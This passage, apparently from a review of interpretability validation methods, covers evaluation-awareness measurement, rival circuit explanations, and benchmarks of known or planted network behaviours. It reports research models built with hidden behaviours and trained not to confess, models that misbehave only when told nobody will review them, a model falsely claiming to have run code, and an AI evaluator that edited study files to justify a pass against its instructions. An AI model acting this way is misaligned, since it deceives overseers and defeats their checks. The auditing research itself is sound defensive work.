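- **Realistic wording.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like ordinary requests. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The comparison with real use is useful, but the 5% cut-off is not a firm boundary. With only 50 coding sessions, 2 false alarms are compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. Small error rates also add up when 50 tokens are checked in each response. If each description had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning an evaluation, and the errors were independent, about 5% of responses would count as aware. If the chance were 1%, 39% would.

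Steering is a weaker check than it appears, because adding a direction related to testing could make the NLA mention tests even if the model did not believe it was being tested. The false alarms in conversations about evaluation design show a similar problem, in which the NLA's output presents a topic of conversation as the model's belief. Realistic rewording is more persuasive because it changes the input without directly inserting the concept of a test. But it may also remove phrases that the NLA associates with benchmarks, whether or not the model concludes anything from them.

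The measure can miss awareness as well. In the blackmail scenario, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it openly. The 50 sampled tokens covered a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, and even descriptions of tokens next to an explicit statement did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to compare evaluations or conditions, rather than treating them as the probability that a model believes it is being tested.

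## Can incompatible explanations pass the same tests?

Checking a description of a network against other evidence works only if rival descriptions predict different results. When incompatible explanations pass the same tests and a paper reports just one of them, the method used may have determined which one.

### What it takes to single out an explanation

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes every interpretability task by three choices:

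- The questions researchers ask of the network, and how much weight each one gets. An example is "What does the network output if we set this neuron to zero?"
- The explanations they allow, such as all circuits or all linear probes.
- The measure of error, D, which compares an explanation's prediction with what the network does.

The score of an explanation e is its average error over the questions q:

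L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, answer predicted by e)

The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest score, apart from differences that the researchers agreed in advance to ignore. Identifiability therefore depends on the three choices as well as on the network. Familiar scores such as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fit this scheme. IIA equals 1 − L when the questions are swaps of activations between runs and each wrong prediction counts as an error of 1.

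The paper applies this definition to its example of two redundant pathways. The network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals X. The allowed explanations are the four possible circuits. Each circuit's prediction is the output the network would give with every node outside the circuit held at zero. If X is 1 half the time, the circuits' predictions are wrong at the following rates.

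| Circuit | No intervention | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A only | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B only | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An ordinary faithfulness test covers only the network without interventions, and three circuits pass it perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the only one that passes all three tests, and it still leaves A and B tied. Swapping these two nodes leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can break the tie.

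Setting A to 1 when X is 0 means patching in A's activation from a run where X is 1. Adding these questions makes the task identifiable. If some allowed explanation is perfect, adding questions can never increase the number of perfect explanations, and dropping questions can never reduce it.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, studied trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simpler logic gates can be combined to produce XOR in several ways, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

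They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate whose values matched the neuron's activations. They found 45,543 consistent readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they looked for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They found 159 placements with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

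These totals can include the same algorithm more than once, because Méloux and colleagues also treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. Some of the circuits may also differ by only a connection or two. More seriously, two different algorithms both achieved perfect IIA, a stricter test than ordinary faithfulness.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. The researchers skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable, so the true number of readings is higher. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

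Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, so networks that perform many tasks may have fewer alternative explanations. But when the researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. An exhaustive search isn't possible in a language model, so these experiments can't show how many explanations fit a typical language model finding.

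### Too little evidence or too many pathways

Incompatible explanations can pass the same tests for two reasons, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls underspecification and overdetermination. Underspecification means that the evidence is insufficient to tell the explanations apart. For example, the CCS loss could not distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for the word "Banana". The paper's main remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for instance by limiting what a probe can learn. Data for which the explanations make different predictions also help, as they did for CCS.

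Overdetermination means that the network actually has several pathways, each enough to produce the behaviour. More inputs don't help, because A and B have the same value on every input. Allowing fewer explanations can make matters worse, as the preference for small circuits did. The remedy is to intervene on each pathway separately. If no available intervention distinguishes the candidates, researchers should report all of them, for example by saying that either pathway is consistent with the data.

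This remedy is harder to apply in a large network. A backup component may become active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions will reveal it. Even a perfect score on a richer test doesn't show that an explanation is correct, since another explanation may also score perfectly, especially if the test allows very flexible maps.

### Two accounts of the same network

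The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns small networks that learn to combine reorderings. There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and doing one reordering after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group. The network receives two reorderings, a and b, and must output their combination, ab. It has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Group theory provides ways, called representations, to assign a matrix ρ(a) to each reordering so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). In their account, the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

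tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c = ab.

They had several kinds of evidence. The scores predicted from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits. Nearly all of the embeddings lay in the space of these two representations, and they could recover the product matrices from the hidden layer almost exactly. Removing the product for the main representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, but removing the parts they considered noise did no harm.

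In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task with the same architecture. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a simple case where the matrices are single numbers. Instead, most neurons had only a few distinct input values, which divided the reorderings into equal-sized classes called cosets, such as "all reorderings that move the object in place 5 to place 1".

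In one example, a neuron helps to determine whether two reorderings combined move an object from place 5 to place 1. The first reordering moves the object from place 5 to some intermediate place, and contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for places 1 to 5. The second moves an object from some place to place 1, and contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for the same places. The contributions add up to zero only if the two places match, which means that the object ends up in place 1. If both are place 2, for instance, the contributions are −2 and 2. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, but other neurons with the signs reversed detect those cases. Each active neuron therefore rules out one possible move, and together the neurons leave only the right answer.

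Matrix multiplication and counting shared cosets can produce the same outputs. Under matrix multiplication, an answer's score is a trace. For the main representation, this trace equals the number of objects that ab and c put in the same place, minus one. The right answer scores 5 − 1 = 4, and an answer with two objects swapped scores 3 − 1 = 2. A network that counts shared cosets of this kind ranks the answers in the same order, so the match between predicted scores and logits was weak evidence for matrix multiplication in particular.

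Stander and colleagues tested their account with interventions on 128 networks, and the results matched their predictions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, later repeated these interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of integers modulo 53 has no useful cosets, so those networks can't be using cosets. The table shows average accuracy.

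| Intervention | Reorderings | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The last intervention also lowered the loss in both kinds of network. Stander and colleagues had argued that cosets explained this improvement and matrix multiplication did not. But the same pattern appears in networks where the coset account must be false, so these interventions provided little support for the account, although different results could have counted against it.

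### What settled the dispute

Wu and colleagues found that both papers had described individual neurons correctly. Each neuron belonged to one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had said, and was nearly constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had said. Together, these properties imply a more specific structure, in which the representation's matrices permute a small set of vectors. For the main representation, the set contains five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and reordering the objects reorders the vectors in the same way. The network uses at least one neuron for every pair of these vectors. Neither earlier paper had explained how the neurons combine to give the answer.

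To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs about accuracy:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate a minimum for how far its right answer leads every other answer.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network could reduce this lead.
4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must answer these correctly.

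For example, if the idealised lead is 5 and the real network could reduce it by at most 3, the right answer is guaranteed. If the network could reduce it by 6, there is no guarantee. A false explanation weakens the guarantee but can't make it false. The proof must also take less time than trying every input, because trying every input requires no explanation.

In the new account, the idealised network treats every pair of inputs alike, so a single run finds its lead. The method guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 trained networks, and it took about a third of the time needed to try every input. Under the coset account, the guaranteed accuracy was 0% for every network. The matrix account did not explain how the ReLU neurons multiply, and Wu and colleagues could not derive a useful guarantee from it.

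The new account also explained why networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest suitable set of vectors has five for the common representation, which requires at least 25 neurons, and ten for the rare one, which requires at least 100.

These results strongly support the new account in the networks with good guarantees, but 45% of the networks departed from it, for instance by leaving out some pairs of vectors. The guarantee of 0% is also weaker evidence against the coset account than it may seem. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof may have made overly pessimistic assumptions where that account gave no details.

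Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, say the original accounts were partly correct but could not be compared because of their methods. They use the case to argue for a platform where researchers can continually review and replicate published findings. The accounts did become comparable once Wu and colleagues put them through the same test. Part of the apparent conflict also arose because the accounts were incomplete, since the two papers had described different properties of the same neurons.

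### Circuits that change with the prompts

Similar ambiguity appears when researchers extract circuits from language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a circuit depends on the words in the prompts when the task stays the same. The model had to continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The five conditions were four token-frequency bands, from rare to common, and a control that mixed them. The researchers extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

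The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, but further tests suggested that the model copies rare and common words by the same mechanism. Connections found only in one band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The computation also still worked when internal activations were exchanged between bands. Makou and colleagues call this misleading appearance of separate mechanisms "phantom specialization".

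They attribute this to the search removing connections one at a time. If either of two connections would do, a small difference in the prompts can determine which one remains. Repeated extractions from the same band also gave different circuits, so a difference between two kinds of prompt means little if it is no larger than the difference between two extractions from one kind.

Testing whole components instead of individual connections made the circuits look more accurate than they were and their differences harder to see, because it kept all of a component's outgoing connections, including those the search had removed.

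Some variation between prompts may still be real. Franco and colleagues (2026), cited by Makou and colleagues, found that circuits traced for individual Mary-and-John prompts fell into recurring families. Those prompts differed in structure as well as in how common their words were, so the model may have processed them differently. Testing each family's circuit on the other families' prompts would help show whether the differences matter. The copying result comes from one simple task and models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, but it shows that different circuits don't always mean different mechanisms.

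### Does there have to be one right explanation?

A realist would reply that a network does run one particular algorithm, whatever researchers can currently prove about it. The group-operations case gives this view some support, because a better explanation reconciled two rival accounts. The two-pathway network also has a definite structure, which the right interventions reveal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that realism may be correct but points out that realist claims still require identifiability, because a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm.

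Such evidence may not always exist. Méloux and colleagues compare the problem to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different underlying quantities but give identical predictions. A network's weights fix every step of its arithmetic, but they may not determine which simpler algorithm best summarises those steps.

Pragmatists hold that an explanation need only be useful, for example for predicting or controlling the network. Méloux and colleagues note that defenders of distributed alignment search used this argument in the dispute over "interpretability illusions". But explanations that are equally useful for one purpose may not be for another. In the two-pathway network, the circuit containing only A predicts the normal output perfectly, but it doesn't show how to switch the behaviour off, because removing A changes nothing. A pragmatist therefore has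 to state the purpose, test the explanation for that purpose and compare the result with a null model.

Both views also face the objection that causal tests depend on the analyst's choice of variables. Before testing whether one part of a network causes another, researchers have to choose which units to study, such as neurons, attention heads, directions or whole layers, and define concepts such as "truthfulness". Causal methods can compare explanations built from these variables, but they can't establish that the variables were the right ones to choose. The explanation that fits best is therefore the best only among those the chosen variables can express.

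The results still aren't arbitrary, because once researchers have fixed the questions, the allowed explanations and the measure of error, how well each explanation fits is a matter of fact. The three accounts of the group networks used matrices, cosets and sets of vectors as their variables, and only the sets of vectors led to a useful guarantee. Researchers can make such choices easier to challenge by publishing their definitions and examples that people have checked by hand to see whether each variable measures what its name suggests.

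## How are validation methods themselves tested?

A control that rejects every finding is as uninformative as one that accepts them all. For example, when Ma and colleagues' search rejected all 248 candidate reasoning features, it was hard to tell whether the features were mislabelled or the search was too strict.

Passing a validation test is evidence for a finding only if the test accepts real findings more often than false ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 published circuits are real. A test that accepts 90% of the real circuits and 10% of the false ones will accept 18 real and 8 false, so 69% of the accepted circuits are real. If the test also accepts 90% of the false circuits, it will accept 72 of them, and only 20% of the accepted circuits are real, the same share as before testing. Researchers can measure these acceptance rates only on cases where they already know the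 answer, as Korznikov and colleagues did when they planted features in artificial activations.

### Networks with known circuits

The most direct way to know a network's circuit is to write it yourself. Tracr does this by compiling a short program into the weights of a transformer. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that these transformers are very different from trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and their features don't overlap in superposition. A method that works on a compiled transformer may therefore fail on a trained one.

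Gupta and colleagues trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, 85 from compiled programs and one from a simplified Mary-and-John circuit. During training, they made the same swap of activations between inputs in the program and in the matching part of the network, and trained the network to match the program's output. Other parts of the network could still take part in the computation. For example, if the program computes 3x + 2, one unit could output 3x + 2 while two units outside the intended circuit output x and −x, which cancel. Swapping the intended unit would still give the right answer, but swapping just one of the extra units would change the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped activations outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output.

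They then tested five methods for finding circuits on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed a method that learns which components to keep. Earlier comparisons, which treated circuits found by hand as correct, had not found a clear difference between the two. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patches without running each one, did poorly in its basic form, but a more accurate version was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

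The way Gupta and colleagues made the networks may have affected this ranking. They found very small gradients in the networks, possibly because they had trained them until every swap gave the right output, and small gradients would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The known circuits also depend on the kind of ablation, because components outside them had no effect under mean ablation but did under zero ablation.

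In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared methods on four language models and one trained network with a known Mary-and-John circuit. For the known circuit, they scored how well each method ranked real connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is guessing. For the language models, they measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes and averaged the distance from perfect faithfulness, where 0 is best. The table gives some of the results.

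| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, Mary-and-John task (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Basic attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Basic attribution patching, swapped inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| More accurate attribution patching, swapped inputs | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Patching each connection gave the best score on GPT-2 small but scored below random on a different network, whose circuit is known. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts for this slow method, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict their joint effect. A method can therefore produce very faithful circuits in one network and fail to find the true circuit in another, though this doesn't prove that the faithful circuit in GPT-2 small is wrong.

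The two benchmarks also give different results for basic attribution patching, which did poorly on Gupta and colleagues' 16 networks and fairly well on the single known circuit in MIB. Gupta and colleagues regard their networks as a minimum standard because they think a method that fails on them won't give faithful results in large models. But a method could fail because of the networks' unusual gradients and still work on ordinary models. Success on these networks is also limited evidence, because each one performs only one task.

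The other half of MIB tests methods that look for a variable, such as whether an addition problem requires carrying a one. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best overall, while sparse autoencoder features were no better than individual entries of the activation. On the carrying variable, DAS averaged an interchange intervention accuracy of 31% in Gemma and 54% in Llama. Nobody knows whether the language models use these variables, so these low scores could mean either that DAS missed the carrying variable or that the models add numbers in another way.

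*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, which attracted only four teams but produced better scores. One team resampled the prompts and discarded connections whose estimated effect kept changing sign. Another combined the results of several search methods. These gains are in faithfulness and may not mean better recovery of true circuits, because the paper gives no score on the known circuit for any of the new methods. In the search for variables, nonlinear maps improved results greatly. Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can match an algorithm to a random network, so these gains also need a comparison with random networks.

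### Language models with planted behaviours

Researchers can't yet write a full language model as a program, but they can train a model to behave in a certain way and see whether an investigator discovers it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They trained half the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and half on documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess to its behaviour, some with a weaker method and the rest with a stronger one.

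An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, in which another model wrote many passages for the target to continue. Most of the gain came from the models trained on documents, where success exceeded 80%.

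The usefulness of tools that read or changed activations also depended on how the models were trained. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference in models trained on conversations. A benchmark with only the first kind of model would have overstated how widely these tools help.

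The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence, so a tool can have a low success rate even when it finds something useful. The agent also gets ten guesses, so some of its successes may be luck. Running the same agent on the original Llama model would show how often its guesses include the right behaviour by chance.

Matched pairs of models provide a cleaner test. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when the prompt said that nobody would review their answers. They also trained five control models that never misbehaved. Ten standard attacks produced the bad behaviour equally often in both groups. They then trained each model on open examples of the behaviour while updating only a small random share of its parameters. When they updated 5% of the parameters, the models that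 already had the behaviour learned to show it more generally, and did so faster than their controls.

Because the researchers knew the answers, they could also see a case where the method failed. When they trained every model on every behaviour, again with 5% of parameters, all five struggled to learn laziness, including the one with hidden laziness. An auditor who didn't know the answer could have taken that model's result as evidence that it was not lazy.

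Kane and colleagues also tried the method on behaviours that nobody had planted. A large search by other researchers had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. After Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters in a small add-on to the model, its score for false claims about code was 64% of its score after they trained all the add-on's parameters. For the other two behaviours, the figure was 0%. This supports the method outside planted cases, but the prompt search could have missed a behaviour, and safety training might make anger and drug advice harder to teach for reasons unrelated to whether they are hidden.

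### Traces of narrow training

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find because of how researchers plant them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models trained on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

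δ_j = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation) at token j

The researchers converted these differences into words. They also added the differences to the model's activations while it answered ordinary questions. For the baking model, the words included "Culinary", and when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist with the differences added, the model wrote about baking. An AI agent with this information identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models after at most five further questions. The best agent without it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

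The researchers suspect that the model overfits because every training example shares a topic, so it can lower its loss by always representing that topic. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the original model's, predictions of the training data got worse in all three models tested, and predictions of unrelated text improved in two. Replacing activations along the difference between two random tokens had almost no effect, so these changes were not just a result of disturbing the model's activations.

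Training a model broadly as a chat assistant left little or no trace of this kind. A tool that scores well on narrowly trained models may therefore be detecting a constant topic, and a behaviour that arose in ordinary training might not produce one. Mixing the training data with an equal amount of ordinary text reduced the traces so much that the agents could no longer reliably identify the topic. In one model, however, even a small amount also weakened the false facts the researchers wanted to plant.

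This may help explain the AuditBench results. The models that were harder to audit were trained on conversations, half ordinary and half demonstrating their behaviour, while the others were trained on 40,000 documents about their behaviour. But the two groups also differed in other ways, so testing this explanation would require varying only the amount of ordinary data.

### How many trials a null result needs

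A positive control is a case with a known effect, tested with the same procedure as the case under study. If the procedure misses the known effect, a null result elsewhere is weak evidence that no effect exists. Quirke's function vector was the positive control in the experiments on transferring a computation. The known effect should be about as hard to detect as the one being tested for, because a method that finds a large effect may still miss a small one.

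Researchers also need enough trials. If a behaviour occurs in a share r of runs, the chance of never seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they need

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Actual rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Fifty runs in which a behaviour never appears are decent evidence against it occurring 20% of the time, but very weak evidence against it occurring 1% of the time.

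Comparing two rates takes more runs. The chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size is its statistical power. For 80% power at the usual 0.05 threshold, each condition needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Suppose that steering reduces a bad behaviour from 10% to 5%. Detecting this requires about 430 runs with steering and 430 without. With 50 of each, the power is only about 16%, so five out of six such experiments would miss a real halving of the behaviour. A fall from 50% to 10% would need only about 17 runs in each condition.

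These numbers depend on the runs being independent and representative of the cases of interest. Repeating one scenario 1,000 times gives a precise rate for that scenario but little information about others. The failed attempt to reproduce the introspection result in Llama 3.1 405B had this weakness because it used only two concepts.

### From 141 hypotheses to fewer than 15

Stricter controls reduce false positives but can also reject real effects. In Kendiukhov's gene-activity study, about 40 of 141 hypotheses initially looked positive. Testing against null models cut that number to about 27, then to fewer than 15. To pass the strictest test, a finding had to score above the 95th percentile of the scores under every null model.

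Large effects were no more reliable than small ones. Kendiukhov measured many of them by how much a feature improved the prediction of which genes regulate each other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one hypothesis, the improvement was 0.112 and looked positive in all six combinations of tissue and data split, but only one of the six survived the null comparison. For another, about whether genes that activate or repress others fall into matching groups, the improvement was only 0.094 but beat its nulls in all 22 tests. Adding more information from gene databases raised that improvement to as much as 0.134, but then none of nine combinations survived. The added information improved the predictions but didn't reveal more about the network.

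Choosing a null that matched a known confounder also mattered. Genes active in the same cells tend to lie close together in the network's activations, whether or not one regulates the other. One measure of distance improved predictions by 0.017. Its advantage fell to 0.008, and was no longer significant in two of three tissues, when the null shuffled labels only among gene pairs with similar joint activity.

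Nobody knows the real structure of these networks, so the study can't show how many of the rejected hypotheses were correct, and its final count doesn't estimate how many hypotheses are true. If all 141 were false and each were tested once at the 0.05 threshold, about seven would pass by chance. Requiring hypotheses to pass in several tissues should lower that number. But the hypotheses that passed are not independent discoveries, because the AI system that ran the study built later hypotheses on earlier successes and tested them on the same tissues.

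### When AI agents repeat published research

One way to evaluate interpretability research done by AI agents is to check whether an agent reaches the same conclusions as a published study. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component did. The agent could choose its own prompts, patch activations and inspect attention. Another language model judged whether its explanations matched the published ones.

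The agent seemed competitive with the human researchers, but a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and could not run experiments did about as well. The evaluation compared only the conclusions, so the agent got no credit for testing its hypotheses on new prompts, and the comparison did not show whether those tests had helped.

The published answers were also imperfect. One study had labelled a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time, so an agent that correctly rejected the label would have lost marks.

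The most serious problem was that Claude already knew at least one of the answers. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any data, it listed the heads by number and described their roles. For another task, it guessed an algorithm close to the published one. This wasn't obvious from its normal work, where it didn't mention knowing the circuit, mostly used different terms and still made mistakes.

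To test whether the agent used its evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues replaced the results of its experiments with a mixture:

(1 − α) × real results + α × shuffled results

The agent's accuracy fell sharply once the noise level α exceeded about 0.7, so memory can't explain all of its performance. Lower noise had little effect, but this result is ambiguous because the agent may have relied on memory or found the remaining pattern in the data. Testing agents on a newly trained network with a known circuit would avoid both memorised answers and doubtful labels.

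Haklay and colleagues also proposed a measure that doesn't need a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They measured the effect of every swap, then scored each proposed grouping from −1 to 1 on how well it put interchangeable heads together. For the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. The measure can support a grouping, but it can't show whether the description of what a group does is right.

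### Grading a study by rerunning its code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI evaluator that reads a study, reruns its code and tests whether the findings extend to new data or models. They applied it to 20 studies by AI agents and 10 code repositories by human researchers. The evaluator found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had identified, plus 51 others. Its agreement with the reviewers was above 80%, but fell to about 45% on average when it could not run the code.

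Some of the problems undermined the studies' conclusions. One AI-written study claimed strong support for a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another reported a correlation of 0.66, but a rerun gave 0.72 because the original code had silently used only the first 20 examples. In a third, ablating the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components.

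More than 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility check, but a failure didn't necessarily mean that a finding was wrong. Missing packages and coding errors counted as failures, even in some cases where the original agent had fixed them, and a study failed a check if any of three evaluation runs failed it. Only one person reviewed each study, and all the reviewers were co-authors of the paper. The evaluator also needs supervision, because in early runs it sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this.

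Rerunning code is good at catching missing data, hidden choices and claims that contradict the results, but it misses most artifacts that don't come from coding errors. For example, rerunning the original salmon analysis would produce the same 16 voxels each time. To detect such artifacts, an evaluator would also need to run a null model or add a missing correction.

### Preregistration and outside audits

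Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, data, analysis and criterion for success before seeing the results. It prevents researchers from choosing the best head, metric or scenario afterwards and presenting it as their original prediction. Huang's planned follow-up shows its value, since the apparent selectivity of the five attention heads shrank by more than half. Kane and colleagues used preregistered criteria to decide which AuditBench models showed their planted behaviour clearly enough to include, so they could not drop a model because their method had failed on it.

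Exploratory research is difficult to preregister because researchers often don't know what they are looking for. They can explore on one set of prompts or models and preregister a test on another. Even then, the plan can specify the wrong null or a measure that can't support the claim, and following the plan will reproduce the mistake.

Independent reviewers might notice such mistakes, but they have little incentive to look. Lan and colleagues argue that checking small parts of existing papers brings less recognition than publishing new ones, and that useful criticism gets lost in social media threads and private messages. Their proposed platform would collect replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and credit their contributors. It would also link each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it, and warn readers if one of those assumptions failed.

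One objection is that fixed standards could discourage new methods or become a checklist that weak studies can pass. Lan and colleagues answer that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that passing them should be only one part of judging a study. They cite reporting standards in biology and medicine as precedents. They have not yet built the platform, so there is no direct evidence that it would catch more errors in interpretability research.

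MIB provides a limited outside check. Researchers submit their circuits, and the organisers score them on private test data. This makes it harder to tune a method to the test, but all entrants still optimise the same metric. An audit could go further by mixing networks with and without planted circuits or behaviours and not telling the auditors which are which. The auditors' error rates would show how much weight to give their judgement on networks where the answer is unknown.
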